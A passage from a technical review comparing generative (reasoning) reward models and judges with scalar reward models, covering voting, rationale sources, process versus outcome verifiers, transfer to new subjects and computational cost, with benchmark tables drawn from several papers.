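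Reasoning didn't help when the loss stayed the same. The judge trained on filtered rationales and the verdict-token judge both learned by next-token prediction, but the rationale-trained judge scored 1.8 points lower on RewardBench, close to the untrained judge's score. The DPO-trained judge differs from the verdict-token judge in both its reasoning and its loss, and the effects of the two can't be separated because the experiment has no verdict-token judge trained with DPO.

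Training on UltraInteract produced a much bigger gap. The dataset covers mathematics, code and logic, so RewardBench's Reasoning section tests similar subjects from a different source, while the other sections test different domains.

| Reward model | UltraInteract (in-distribution) | RewardBench Reasoning | Other RewardBench sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
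| Scalar | about 94% | below 50% | below the untrained judge |
| Verdict-token judge | about 94% | 70.8% | below the untrained judge |
| Reasoning judge, trained with DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

The DPO-trained judge trails by about four points in distribution but leads the verdict-token judge by 16.4 points on RewardBench Reasoning. A scalar model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so a score below that suggests a misleading cue in the test pairs. The comparison with the verdict-token judge is therefore more informative about reasoning. On the other sections, training lowered the reasoning judge's score by three points relative to the untrained judge, which is an important control because it shows what the backbone could already do.

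The paper's abstract reports an out-of-distribution advantage of 10 to 45% over scalar models. The upper end fits the UltraInteract result, where a 45-point gap would place the scalar model at about 42% on RewardBench Reasoning. A 10-point gap after training on UltraFeedback would place it at about 72% on RewardBench as a whole. The benefit of reasoning over a verdict token is a separate comparison. With voting, it was 3.0 points in one experiment and 16.4 in the other.

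### How much of the gain comes from voting

If a judge reaches the right verdict on a comparison in 60% of its runs, the majority verdict of 32 runs is right about 87% of the time. If only 40% of runs are right, voting lowers the chance of a right verdict to about 13%. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy if the comparisons where most runs are right outnumber those where most are wrong. It doesn't help a verdict-token judge in the same way, because 32 sampled letters only estimate a probability that the judge already outputs.

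Mahan and colleagues report accuracy with and without voting after each round of DPO training on UltraFeedback:

| Round | RewardBench, one judgment | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 82.6% |

The headline score of 81.9% matches the second-round model's score with voting. With one judgment, the same model scores 78.5%, slightly below the verdict-token judge's 78.9%. The paper's text gives a somewhat larger gain from voting, 3.8 points, which would put the single-judgment score at 78.1%. Without voting, even the third-round model is only 0.3 points ahead of the verdict-token judge. Almost all of the reasoning judge's advantage on this test therefore depends on running it 32 times.

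A single sampled judgment may understate what reasoning adds, though, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a lot of randomness in the rationale. With greedy decoding, a judge writes the most probable token at each step instead. When Liu and colleagues tried both on DeepSeek-GRM, its average over four benchmarks was 67.9% with one sample at a temperature of 0.5, 69.9% with greedy decoding and 71.0% with 32 votes. Greedy decoding thus recovered about two-thirds of the voting gain with only one rationale. If the same were true of the Llama judge, it would lead the verdict-token judge by about two points.

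Voting is less likely to explain the UltraInteract result. It added 4.9 points on RewardBench overall, and would have to add more than three times that on the Reasoning section to account for the 16.4-point lead.

Some of the benefit of voting comes from finer scores rather than better reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, so two answers can easily tie at 7, and the tie is then broken at random. When the scores from four runs are added, the totals might be 29 and 27. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in a pairwise judge, where weighting eight votes by the probability of the verdict token raised the average from 67.6% to 68.1%.

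### Reasoning with a numerical output

A hybrid design can separate the effect of the rationale from that of the output format. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built CLoud, which writes a critique of one answer and then applies a reward head to the full text, including the critique. They compared it with an ordinary scalar model built from the same backbone. Both models read one answer, output one number and are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and number of training passes for each.

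Adding the critique raised RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 points with Llama-3-8B and 5.84 points with Llama-3-70B, with gains in all four sections. So reasoning can help even when the model doesn't state a verdict in words. Voting explains little of this gain, because averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques added at most 0.70 points, and only on the Reasoning section. The benefit was smaller when the models picked the best of 16 answers to each prompt in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. There, CLoud raised the win rate of the selected answers by 1.84 points with the 8B model and 0.89 points with the 70B.

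In this comparison, CLoud still gets more training information than the scalar model. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, labelled the training pairs and wrote detailed critiques of every answer. CLoud learned to imitate those critiques before it learned to score, while the scalar model received only the labels. A fairer baseline would also train on the critiques but score answers without writing a critique first.

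Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison at a larger scale. They built DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma-2-27B and reimplemented several other designs on the same backbone: a pointwise scalar model, a critique-then-score model based on CLoud, a PairRM that reads both answers, and a pairwise reasoning judge. They tested the models on RewardBench, on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and on two parts of the PPE benchmark. PPE Preference contains crowdsourced choices between answers, and PPE Correctness contains answers to problems with a checkable solution.

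| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, one answer | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| Critique, then score | 82.0% | 67.1% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| PairRM | 87.1% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| Pairwise reasoning judge | 83.4% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
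| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-GRM averages 1.3 points more than the pointwise scalar model. With one random sample, it would trail by 0.7 points. The pairwise reasoning judge, which had nearly the same training, trails the scalar model by 0.8 points even with greedy decoding.

Even the 1.3-point lead is uncertain, because the paper's RewardBench figures conflict. Its main table gives the pointwise scalar model 81.7% and PairRM 87.1%, but the section scores in its appendix average 87.1% for the scalar model and 81.7% for PairRM. One table must have the two models swapped. If the appendix is right, the scalar model's overall average rises to 70.0%, about level with DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9%.

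DeepSeek-GRM's lead over the scalar model on RMB comes entirely from harmlessness, just as most of the Llama judge's lead came from Safety. On harmlessness, DeepSeek-GRM scores 76.1%, while the scalar model is near chance at 51.0%. On helpfulness, the scalar model is ahead, picking the better answer in 83.0% of pairs compared with 80.5% for DeepSeek-GRM.

On PPE Correctness, the scalar model scores higher than DeepSeek-GRM in all five subject areas. The gap is widest on short programming problems, where the scalar model scores 68.8% and DeepSeek-GRM 50.1%. This is surprising if reasoning helps mainly by letting a judge check the work. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct solutions, whereas a judge has to be good enough at the problem to examine the solution. Their follow-up supports the point about judges. DeepSeek-GRM often couldn't produce a correct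 solution itself but could compare answers with one, and its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when they gave it the correct solution for reference.

The critique-then-score model scores between the scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM on both benchmarks. Adding a critique to the scalar model raises its RMB score by 5.5 points and lowers its PPE Correctness score by 4.3. DeepSeek-GRM scores another 5.6 points higher on RMB and another 2.6 lower on PPE Correctness. The critique seems to account for about half of the total change on RMB and more than half on PPE Correctness. The rest could come from written scores, reading all the answers together or reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek-GRM differs from the critique-then-score model in all three.

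The training data differed too. In its first training stage, DeepSeek-GRM learned from about a million general instruction examples alongside its judging examples. The scalar baselines were trained on the preference data from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage. In a version of the judge without reinforcement learning, removing the instruction examples cut the average score from 68.8% to 63.3%, well below the scalar model's. On RMB, however, the reduced judge still beat the scalar model, 63.2% to 57.9%.

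Liu and colleagues also tested how well the models detect errors in single answers, which removes the benefit of reading answers side by side. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.2 and the scalar model 69.3 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which random scoring gives 50. But only DeepSeek-GRM had been trained on ratings of single answers.

### Reasoning against verdict-only training

Another way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to train the same backbone with and without it, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct in *RM-R1*. Their judge first decides whether a comparison concerns chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them to both answers. For reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, it solves the problem before looking for errors. They trained the judge first on about 8,700 rationales written by stronger models, then with reinforcement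 learning on a larger set of preference pairs.

The control gives its verdict immediately. Another version first learns from the teacher's rationales but then trains on verdicts alone, so it also answers without reasoning.

| Training | Reasons before the verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | No | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Teacher rationales, then verdicts only | No | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
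| Teacher rationales, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

Reasoning adds 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. RewardBench scores are already above 90%, which leaves little room for a difference to show. The middle row suggests that the judge has to write a rationale at test time to benefit, and that exposure to the teacher's rationales isn't enough. The later verdict-only training may also have erased some of what the judge learned from those rationales.

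Chen and colleagues also used supervised learning to train a reasoning judge and a verdict-only judge on only the 9,000 or so examples that have rationales. The reasoning judge scored higher by 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. Most of the RMB gain therefore appears without reinforcement learning. The scalar models in the paper's main results have different backbones and training data, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

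In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) train judges with reinforcement learning and compare pairwise with pointwise judges, offline with online training, and rationales of different lengths and content. They attribute better judgments to the judges learning to outline criteria, write a reference answer for comparison, and recheck the answers. Such comparisons help a developer choose among reasoning judges, but a comparison between two judges that both reason can't measure what reasoning adds.

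### Which rationales transfer

Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on rationales written by a model that had already been given the right verdict. This judge did well on data like its training set but got worse on other data with every round. All scores use 32 votes.

| Round | UltraFeedback (in-distribution) | RewardBench | UltraInteract (in-distribution) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
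| 1 | 73.1% | 75.8% | 85.1% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

The first two columns of scores are for the judge trained on UltraFeedback, and the last two are for the judge trained on UltraInteract. The UltraInteract judge's in-distribution accuracy rises by 5.7 points while its RewardBench accuracy falls by 10.4, so a developer who checked only held-out training data would see an improvement and continue.

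Mahan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. Rationales written after the fact are off-policy, meaning the judge would have been unlikely to generate them itself. Training on them teaches the judge to predict a verdict from someone else's reasoning. On an unfamiliar task, it has to generate its own rationale, which may look quite different, and it has little practice in drawing a verdict from its own reasoning. Self-generated rationales are on-policy, so training on them avoids the mismatch.

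A difference in learning rates weakens this explanation. The judge trained on after-the-fact rationales had a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 times that of the other judges. A high learning rate can make a model fit its training data closely and lose abilities it had before, which would produce the same pattern. Training judges on both kinds of rationale at the same rate would show which explanation is right.

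Ankner and colleagues test this more cleanly by changing the critiques used to train CLoud's reward head, which normally come from the model itself. When they used the teacher's critiques instead, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points with the 8B backbone and 3.03 with the 70B. In both versions the model writes its own critiques at test time, so the drop directly shows how much accuracy is lost by training the head on critiques from a different source. The teacher still influences CLoud's own critiques, because the model learned to write them by imitating the teacher's.

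Training a judge on its own rationales doesn't always raise its accuracy. In one experiment, Mahan and colleagues used another model's rationales for the first round of filtered training and the judge's own for the next two. When the first-round rationales came from GPT-4, RewardBench accuracy then recovered from 69.6% to 78.3%, as the on-policy explanation predicts. When they came from Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 77.1% to 63.4%, even though the judge was by then training on its own rationales.

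Training rationales don't always have to be on-policy or written before the verdict is known. The teacher models for RM-R1 wrote rationales to justify verdicts that the researchers had supplied, and supervised training on these alone still gave the 5.1-point gain on RMB. The 32B backbone may have been better able to absorb another model's reasoning than an 8B one, and the rationales followed a strict structure that the judge could reproduce.

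A rationale written by someone who has already seen the verdict can skip the reasoning needed to reach it. Liu and colleagues used some rationales written this way in the first stage of training and noticed that the critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Even so, mixing them with rationales written without the verdict worked better than using either kind alone. Removing the rationales written with the verdict lowered the judge's average score by 0.8 points, and removing those written without it lowered the score by 1.4.

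### Training on the quality of the rationale

If training rewards only the verdict, a judge can earn full reward with a bad argument. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found flawed critiques behind 20 to 30% of leading judges' correct verdicts on comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. For one 7B version of RM-R1, the figure was 44%. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with flawed reasoning, since few wrong derivations end in the right number.

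These rates depend on what counts as flawed. The researchers had a language model compare each critique with the human one, so a valid critique that raised a different point could be counted as flawed. They checked the method on 49 hand-labelled examples, and its best version for core arguments agreed with about 92% of the labels.

They then made the comparison part of the training reward. A judgment with the wrong verdict earns 0. One with the right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if its critique is similar enough to the human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a similar measure to evaluate critiques. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist and matches the judge's claims to it, and the score is

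$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a+h},$$

where $M$ is the total strength of the matches, $a$ the number of claims in the critique and $h$ the number of items on the checklist. A critique with six claims that fully matches three of four items scores 0.6. Padding it with six more claims that match nothing would lower the score to 0.375.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the bonus improved accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons, an in-distribution test, for both 7B and 8B backbones. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, report gains on other data with DeCERT, a method that needs no human critiques. Language models score each rationale on whether the evidence supports its claims, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows. The method takes the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores on the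 other two can't make up for a lack of valid evidence.

DeCERT uses these scores to build pairs for DPO, always ranking a judgment with the right verdict above one with the wrong verdict. When every sampled judgment of a comparison has the right verdict, DeCERT pairs the best rationale with the worst, so the judge can still learn from a comparison that verdict-only training would skip. Sun and colleagues trained judges on HelpSteer3 and compared them with judges trained on verdicts from the same source data.

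| Backbone | Training signal | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict and rationale | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and rationale | 76.2% | 52.0% |

The gains range from 2.7 to 3.7 points across both backbones and both test sets. On RM-Bench, they are smaller in mathematics (1.9 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen) than in chat (5.0 and 4.7 points). Some of the gain on JudgeBench may come from greater consistency, since a judge must be right in both answer orders. On HelpSteer3, DeCERT judges changed their verdicts less often than untrained judges when the answers were swapped.

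The rationales also responded better to evidence. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. The untrained Llama judge updated its assessment of that fact in 64.5% of cases and the DeCERT version in 88.9%. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a rationale can mention the right evidence without causing the verdict, so this tests what the judge writes and only indirectly how it decides.

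When verdict-only training also included the pairs in which both verdicts are right, the share of RM-Bench comparisons that the judge got right in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. These pairs add about 3,000 training examples as well as information about rationale quality. Adding the same number of pairs with the "better" and "worse" rationale labels assigned at random would show how much of the 6.2-point gain depends on DeCERT's scores.

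## Transfer to subject areas absent from training

Worked answers to exam questions show domain shift more clearly than preference data do. The task is the same in every subject (solve the problem step by step), and an answer key shows which solutions are right. Reward models that check solutions, called verifiers, also take one solution at a time as input, whether they output a number or write a rationale, so pairwise input doesn't complicate the comparison between scalar and generative models.

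### Scoring a whole solution or each step

An outcome model gives a solution one score, while a process model scores every step. *ContextPRM* (2025), a paper about a process model of the same name, includes an example question about which vitamin is required for fatty acid beta-oxidation. The correct answer is riboflavin, but the example's four-step solution describes biotin as crucial in the second step and chooses it in the last. The paper reports scores of 1.00, 0.01, 1.00 and 0.34 for the four steps.

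To rank solutions, a system has to combine each solution's scores into one. In this example, the minimum is 0.01, the average is 0.59 and the last score is 0.34. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *VersaPRM* that using the minimum worked best for their own scalar process model.

An outcome model also reads the steps, but its training label records only whether the final answer is right. Both kinds come in a scalar and a generative version:

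| | One score per solution | One score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A classification head outputs the probability that the solution is correct | The head outputs a probability after each step, and the system takes the minimum |
| Generative | The model writes a rationale, then answers "Yes" or "No" | The model writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error, then answers "Yes" or "No" |

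Both generative versions use the probability of the final "Yes" as the score.

### Four verifiers on one backbone

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained all four versions from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model already trained to reason at length. The training questions come from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice exam that covers 14 domains, including law, philosophy, physics and engineering. Zeng and colleagues had assembled the data, which consists of 5,750 questions and 84,098 solutions, all of the solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

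The outcome labels came from the answer key. For the step labels, Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct find the first wrong step in each solution. They checked a sample of 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of solutions have correct labels.

For the main test, five language models wrote solutions to 2,063 other MMLU-Pro questions, and each verifier picked the best of 16 solutions per question. The generative versions averaged ten rationales per solution. The table gives the share of questions for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over five runs. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, picks the most common answer.

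| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
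| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The generative outcome model beats the better of the two scalar models by 2.0 to 5.0 points. The generative process model is level with the scalar models on average, and it beats both of them on solutions by gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive, which is true only in comparison with the generative outcome model.

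These results are in-domain because the test questions, though new, come from the same exam and the same 14 domains as the training questions. Each row covers solutions written by a different model. The generative outcome model has its largest lead on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only one of these models that also wrote the training solutions. If generative reward models handled unfamiliar solutions better, that lead should be the smallest, although the five models that wrote the solutions also differ in ability.

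### Science, medicine and law

Lee and colleagues then applied the same verifiers, without further training, to graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), medical exams (MedQA) and law exams (LEXam). They report these results in plots and text, without tables. On GPQA-Diamond, the generative outcome verifier beats the other three. On MedQA and LEXam, both generative verifiers clearly beat both scalar ones. The generative outcome verifier leads the generative process verifier on solutions written by SmolLM3-3B and is about level with it on those by gemma-2-9b-it. Lee and colleagues left out solutions by the other three models on these two exams because they were poor even compared with random guessing.

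The generative process model gives better evidence about transfer than the generative outcome model. The outcome model was already well ahead on MMLU-Pro, so a lead on other exams might reflect only general quality. On MMLU-Pro, the generative process model trails both scalar models on SmolLM3-3B's solutions and leads them by less than a point on gemma-2-9b-it's. But it clearly beats both scalar models on SmolLM3-3B's and gemma-2-9b-it's solutions in medicine and law, which is a sign of effective robustness.

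The shift is modest, though, because the training data include 7,806 solutions to law questions and 7,202 to health questions. MedQA and LEXam differ from the training data more in the source of their questions, and probably in difficulty and specialisation, than in subject.

### Training on one subject

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a separate set of verifiers on each MMLU-Pro domain and tested them on that same domain. The scalar verifiers were much less accurate than when trained on all 14 domains, and the outcome version lost slightly more accuracy than the process version. The generative verifiers lost little accuracy and improved in some domains.

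Every verifier here was tested on a subject it had trained on, so this result doesn't show that scalar models fail to transfer. The experiment removed training data from the other subjects, which left the history verifier, for example, with 81 questions and 1,275 solutions, about 1.5% of the full collection. The generative models evidently need fewer examples, which would help a developer with little data in a new field. The scalar models' result implies some transfer between subjects, because a law verifier that learned nothing from the other 13 domains would not get worse when they were removed.

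### What the teacher contributes

The four verifiers share a backbone, but the scalar models learned from labels alone, while the generative models learned from rationales written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with more than twice as many parameters as the backbone. QwQ-32B wrote four rationales for each solution, and Lee and colleagues kept those whose verdicts agreed with the labels. That left 171,780 rationales for the outcome version and 94,156 for the process version.

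As with CLoud, the rationales contain more information than the labels. One training question in law asks whether a shopper has a duty to warn a stranger about a falling display case. A scalar outcome model learns only that the solution is correct, while the generative model learns to write that Good Samaritan laws usually protect people who help but don't require anyone to. Its advantage on a law exam could therefore come from reasoning at test time or from what it learned from QwQ-32B.

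Lee and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Pro tests with Qwen3-8B as the backbone and found the same pattern. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on reasoning learned from DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model used to train the R1-Distill backbones. A second 8B backbone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, also gave the same pattern. But every test used QwQ-32B as the teacher, so the effect of the generative format can't be separated from the effect of the teacher's rationales. The tests also covered only the in-domain exam, and each was run only once, unlike those behind the main results.

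The fairer baseline for CLoud, a scalar model that trains on the teacher's rationales but writes none, would also help test whether the stronger teacher explains the generative model's lead here. Alternatively, the generative model could train on its own rationales, filtered by the same labels. If it still outperformed the ordinary scalar model, the stronger teacher would not explain the lead.

The test procedure also differs, since each generative score averages ten rationales. Lee and colleagues varied this number in their mathematics experiments. Accuracy generally rose with more rationales, and with few rationales the generative process model sometimes did worse than the scalar models.

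### Why checking every step helped so little

On mathematics, with step labels from human annotators, both generative models beat both scalar models, and the generative outcome model was only slightly ahead of the generative process model. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the two generative models averaged 3.7 points. Both generate reasoning before giving a verdict, so reasoning can't explain that gap.

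Lee and colleagues partly blame the filtering of rationales. The filter keeps a rationale for the outcome model if its final verdict is right, but keeps one for the process model only if every step verdict up to the first error matches the labels. About a quarter of the solutions have faulty labels. Longer solutions have more chances for a mismatch, so the filter removes them disproportionately. Overall, it keeps 51% of the outcome rationales and 28% of the process rationales, but only 13.5% of the process rationales in engineering.

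Lee and colleagues measure the effect of filtering on solution length with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the lengths in one set would have to change to match those in another. If three test solutions had 4, 6 and 20 steps and three training solutions had 4, 6 and 8, the distance would be 4. The distance between the MMLU-Pro test set and the training set is 0.202 before filtering. Filtering raises it to 0.532 for the generative outcome model and 3.083 for the generative process model. Across the 14 domains, the correlation between this distance and improvement over majority voting is −0.625 for the generative process model and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the other three models.

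The correlation doesn't show that the length shift causes the weakness. Domains with long solutions also tend to lose the most training data, and the model's improvement correlates almost as strongly with the average length of a domain's solutions (−0.608). Lee and colleagues also tried two remedies, and the results count against length shift as the main cause:

| Generative process model | Rationales that survive | Wasserstein distance | Best-of-16 accuracy |
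|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 28.0% | 3.083 | 64.3% |
| Relaxed filter | 45.5% | 2.001 | 64.8% |
| New step labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.0% | 3.265 | 64.8% |

Relaxing the filter cut the distance by a third, and replacing many of the step labels increased it slightly. Both changes raised accuracy by about half a point. The generative outcome model scored 70.0% on the same solutions.

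Their other explanation is that errors in judging steps accumulate. Suppose that a solution has $T$ steps and that step $t$ is correct with probability $u_t$, given that the earlier steps are. The whole solution is then correct with probability $u_1 u_2 \cdots u_T$. A process model estimates each factor as $\hat{u}_t$ and multiplies the estimates, so on a logarithmic scale its total error is a sum:

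$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t.$$

Let $\xi_t$ be the random part of $\delta_t$, after subtracting its mean. The variance of the sum is

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{Var}(\xi_t) + 2\sum_{s<t} \mathrm{Cov}(\xi_s, \xi_t).$$

Lee and colleagues assume that the variances average at least $\sigma^2$, that only errors within $k$ steps of each other are correlated, and that no covariance is below $-\rho$. At most $kT$ pairs of steps are close enough to matter, which gives

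$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \geq (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and independent errors, the typical error is at least a factor of 1.6 after five steps and 2.4 after twenty. For a generative process model, the bound becomes $(\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$, where $\tau^2$ is the extra variance from sampling the rationale. A separate theorem gives an upper bound on an outcome model's error that doesn't grow with length.

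The theorem about outcome models nearly assumes its conclusion, because one of its premises is that the variance of their error has a limit independent of length. The theorems about process models describe a product of step scores, but the experiments use the minimum step score for the scalar version and one final "Yes" for the generative version. Best-of-16 also depends only on the ranking of solutions to the same question, so an error that affects all 16 equally doesn't change which one is selected. The scalar process model, which should also get worse with length, matches the scalar outcome model on MMLU-Pro, and the process model's improvement over majority voting has almost no correlation with length (−0.058).

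Process models also learn to treat every step after an error as wrong. Some solutions contain a mistake but still reach the right answer, often because a later step corrects it. Such solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, and both process models did particularly badly on them. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome models' accuracy also fell sharply, so these models weren't just recognising correct final answers. Best-of-16 accuracy depends only on whether the selected solution's final answer is right, which suits a model trained on outcome labels.

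### From mathematics to other subjects

Zeng and colleagues tested a larger change of subject by applying existing scalar process models, trained on mathematics, to other fields. They used a weighted vote in which each of 16 solutions counts in proportion to its score. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, this improved on an unweighted vote by 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but by only 0.3 to 0.4 points in law and philosophy, which involve less calculation.

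In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested ThinkPRM, a generative process reward model, outside mathematics. They built it by training R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on only 1,000 rationales written by QwQ-32B-Preview. The baseline had the same backbone but was trained on all 712,000 step labels in the PRM800K mathematics dataset. ThinkPRM outperformed the baseline by 8 points on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

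These leads amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems. If the two verifiers' results differed on 21 physics questions, with ThinkPRM right on 14 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The 8-point lead was also measured at the largest number of candidate solutions, 32, where the baseline's accuracy dropped.

The baseline that Khalifa and colleagues call discriminative is a verdict-token judge, because they trained it to predict the token "+" after a correct step and "-" after an incorrect one. The comparison is therefore evidence about the effect of writing a rationale, but it doesn't test a scalar head.

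The teacher is a less likely explanation here than in the MMLU-Pro experiments, because 1,000 rationales about mathematics can't convey much physics or programming. Most of ThinkPRM's knowledge of those subjects must come from its backbone. The training seems to have mainly taught it to finish a judgment. On mathematics olympiad problems, the backbone without this training failed to give a readable verdict 13.3% of the time, often because it got stuck in a loop or ran out of space. Training cut this to 2.3% and raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 72.8 to 87.3.

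A bigger concern is that the baseline learned from about 98,000 mathematics solutions, so its weakness in other subjects might come from too much mathematics training rather than from the lack of rationales. When Khalifa and colleagues increased ThinkPRM's training set from 1,000 to 65,000 rationales, its results improved on mathematics but got worse on other subjects. They also trained a baseline on 1,000 solutions, but report its results only for mathematics. Testing that baseline on physics and code would do much to settle the question.

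ContextPRM shows that a reward model can transfer to new subjects without writing a rationale. It also predicts "+" or "-" for each step, with no reasoning first. It builds on a process model trained on mathematics and the MMLU-Pro data of Zeng and colleagues, with two changes. The model receives only the question, the previous step and the current step, and its labels reflect both whether the current step is correct and whether it follows from the previous one. In subjects far from mathematics, ContextPRM improves on majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM, the scalar model that Zeng and colleagues trained on the same solutions. Either change alone adds about one point to VersaPRM's accuracy in these subjects, and the two together add 4.3 but lower accuracy in mathematics by 2.2 points.

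The developers then trained ContextPRM on one subject at a time and tested it on all of them. Training on psychology alone improved on majority voting by an average of 3.6 points, and training on philosophy alone by 3.4. VersaPRM, trained on all 14 domains, improved on it by 2.7. Physics and history gave gains of 1.7 and 1.2 points. *ContextPRM* attributes the difference to the amount of logical argument in each subject. History's very small training set could explain its result, but physics has 500 training questions, about as many as psychology. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new labels, so some of the overall gain may come from using a different labeling model. Still, what a verifier learns to check clearly affects how well it transfers, even when it writes no rationale.

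Transfer also depends on how far apart the subjects are. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that process models trained on mathematics did about as well on code as those built for code. Razin and colleagues' scalar models, also trained on mathematics, did much worse on code, but they had only 1,000 training pairs.

There is some evidence against generative judges on tasks where a language model acts in several steps, such as using tools. *AgentRM* (2025) compares an explicit reward model, an implicit one and LLM-as-a-judge on nine such tasks, and the explicit model did best. However, a judge that relies on a prompt is a weak example of a generative judge, given how much training on even 1,000 rationales improved ThinkPRM's backbone. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) takes models trained by reinforcement learning to solve tasks and has them judge their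 own solutions in mathematics, instruction following, code and science. When the judges could read the full reasoning, the model trained on tool use did better than the other single-domain models. Learning to solve one kind of task may therefore help a generative judge with others, though this experiment has no scalar model for comparison.

### The cost of a judgment

Lee and colleagues measured how long each verifier takes on MMLU-Pro solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both scalar models take 0.0005 seconds per solution. The generative outcome model takes 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long. The generative process model is faster, at 0.0306 seconds, because it stops at the first error. Most of the difference between the generative outcome model and the scalar models comes from generating ten rationales per solution. If time is proportional to the number of rationales, a single rationale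 would still take about 11 times as long as a scalar score.

A developer could use the saved time to generate more solutions for the scalar model to choose from, but the gains shrink quickly. With solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, doubling the candidates from 8 to 16 raises the scalar outcome model's accuracy from 64.0% to 64.9%, while the generative outcome model reaches 67.6% with only 8. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose solutions take more computation to produce, the generative outcome model reaches 73.9% with 4 candidates, while the scalar outcome model reaches 72.5% with 8 and 72.2% with 16.

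## Changes in wording, length and format

An answer to a familiar question can still differ from the answers in the training data in length, wording, or formatting, such as the use of headings and bullet points. A reward model that relies on these features can misjudge the answer.

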